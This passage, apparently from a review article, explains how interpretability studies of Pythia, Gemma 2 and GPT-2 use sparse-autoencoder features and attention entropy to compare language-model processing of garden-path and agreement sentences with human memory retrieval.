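A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, so Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks trained to represent a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each list had 32,768 features, and many of the active ones corresponded to something recognisable, such as the object of a verb.

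To find the features that affected Pythia's choice, they measured its preference as

m = P(comma) − P("was")

and estimated how much switching off each feature would change m. Testing every feature directly would have taken too long, so they used the slope of m:

estimated effect = a × ∂m/∂a

where a is the feature's activity. If a is 0.5 and m rises by 0.2 for each unit of activity, switching the feature off should lower m by about 0.1. To make the estimate more accurate, they averaged the slope over several levels of activity.

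This gave 65 influential features for sentences like the one about the politician. For "The guitarist knew the song", where the song can be what the guitarist knew or the subject of a new clause, it gave 155. Most of the features responded to a single word. One responded only to "the", which should not favour either reading. But some features in the higher layers detected subjects, objects or the ends of clauses.

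Hanna and Mueller then tested whether these grammatical features controlled the choice. At "bill", they turned the subject features up and the object features off. They also moved the activation of the end-of-clause features from "bill" to "signed". After these changes, Pythia preferred "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. They also reversed Pythia's preference in sentences like the one about the guitarist.

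Features for both readings were active at the same time, so Pythia represents both rather than selecting one. This fits the suggestion that language models track more readings at once than people do. However, Timkey and colleagues found that this difference does not fully explain why the models' garden-path effects are so small. Hanna and Mueller did not compare the size of their effects with people's reading times.

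They also asked questions about complete sentences. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", people often say that the boy fed the chicken, although the sentence means someone fed the chicken to him. Their first interpretation seems to persist. Pythia could not answer such questions, but Google's larger Gemma 2 got 83% right for sentences like the one about the guitarist and 71% for those like the one about the politician.

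Gemma barely used the grammatical features from its earlier reading to answer the questions, and its accuracy alone would not have revealed this. The features that mattered for its answers had almost no overlap with the earlier ones, and changing the earlier ones hardly affected its accuracy. Many of the features it did use favoured "yes" or "no", including some that were active on phrases like "Of course".

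The experiment shows that some grammatical features affect Pythia's choice, but it doesn't identify other important parts of the mechanism. A set of features that reproduced Pythia's preference exactly would score 1, whereas the sets for the two types of sentence scored 0.20 and 3.48. Getting close to 1 would have required many hundreds of features.

### Attention as a counterpart of memory retrieval

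Transformers look up earlier words through components called attention heads. For each new word, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, for every word so far. The better the match, the more weight the word gets:

weight of word j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / sum over all words i of exp(q · k_i / √d)

Here q · k_j measures how well the query matches the key of word j, and d is the length of each list. The head then collects information from the words in proportion to their weights.

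Transformer attention resembles cue-based retrieval, as Ryu and Lewis noted in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models* (2021). The query corresponds to the cues a reader uses to search memory, and the keys correspond to the features of the stored words. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) connects both attention and cue-based retrieval to the more general principle that people retrieve something more easily when the cues overlap with what they originally stored.

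Ryu and Lewis (2022), in *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval*, measured how widely GPT-2 spread its attention, using entropy:

H = −(sum over all words j of a_j × log₂ a_j)

where a_j is the weight of word j. If a head gives one noun a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it divides its attention equally, the entropy is 1 bit. Higher entropy should mean that the words compete more, as similar words are thought to do in human memory.

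The tests covered several known effects in reading, including the slowdown at "attacked" in "The reporter that the senator attacked". Surprisal does not predict this slowdown, but the entropy of GPT-2's attention rises at the same word, so attention may capture a difficulty that surprisal misses.

The results for agreement errors were mixed. GPT-2's surprisal showed attraction only when the verb was wrong, as people's reading times do. But entropy in an attention head that specialised in subjects and verbs also changed when the verb was correct, where people show no reliable slowdown. Ryu and Lewis say this effect is relatively small when they combine all the heads.

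GPT-2 could have learned attraction from people's mistakes. In a preliminary count of sentences with the wrong verb, misleading nouns were about twice as common as nouns that should not mislead. This would account for a difference of 1 bit, but the difference in GPT-2 was about 3 bits. Copying people's errors may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

These results show that attention changes in some of the places where people have difficulty, but not that these changes cause GPT-2's surprisal to change. Ryu and Lewis say that researchers still need to manipulate attention directly to test this. Futrell and Mahowald cite later work by Ryu and Lewis (2025) as a sign that transformers resemble theories of working memory more closely than one might have expected.

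Another problem is that the smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads. If each one retrieves something at every word, it is unclear which should correspond to a person's memory. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) avoids this by using a network with only one head.

Researchers also have to decide what items memory stores. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention operates over grammatical structures. The second model's attention predicted self-paced reading times better, but each model explained some variation the other did not. The study concludes that people probably store both the words and the structure of a sentence, though this is an inference from how well the models fit reading times.

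### The human strategy is still an inference

Even if an experiment proved that GPT-2 uses attention to find a verb's subject, it would not show that people do anything similar. An equivalent test in people would have to switch off one grammatical feature in a reader's brain. Nobody can do this, and brain stimulation and injuries affect far too many cells at once to substitute for it.

The evidence for the human strategy is indirect. Wagers, Lau and Phillips inferred cue-based retrieval from seven experiments on how people read and judge sentences. *Similarity-based Interference and Faulty Encoding Accounts of Sentence Processing* (Laurinavichyute, 2021) compares retrieval theories with rival theories in which the error arises earlier, when people store the sentence. If the rival theories are right, a network that makes agreement errors through faulty retrieval does not share the human strategy,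 even if its errors closely match people's.

Hanna and Mueller's contrast between Gemma and people has the same limitation. They suggest that Gemma answers questions differently because people build a new grammatical structure when they reanalyse a sentence. But the evidence for that account of people also comes from reading times and answers to questions.

It is also hard to decide what would count as the same mechanism. Shah and colleagues point out that attention heads and layers do not correspond neatly to psychological ideas such as working memory or a parsing strategy. Even a researcher who knows exactly what a head does may still have to argue that it plays the role of human memory.

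Interventions can still lead to new experiments on people, as the number units did. If a model's divided attention corresponds to competition in human memory, people should slow down at a verb when several earlier nouns match its cues, even if the verb is equally predictable in every version of the sentence. Researchers could test this by choosing sentences for which the model's surprisal stays the same while its attention becomes more divided, then measuring how long people take to read them.
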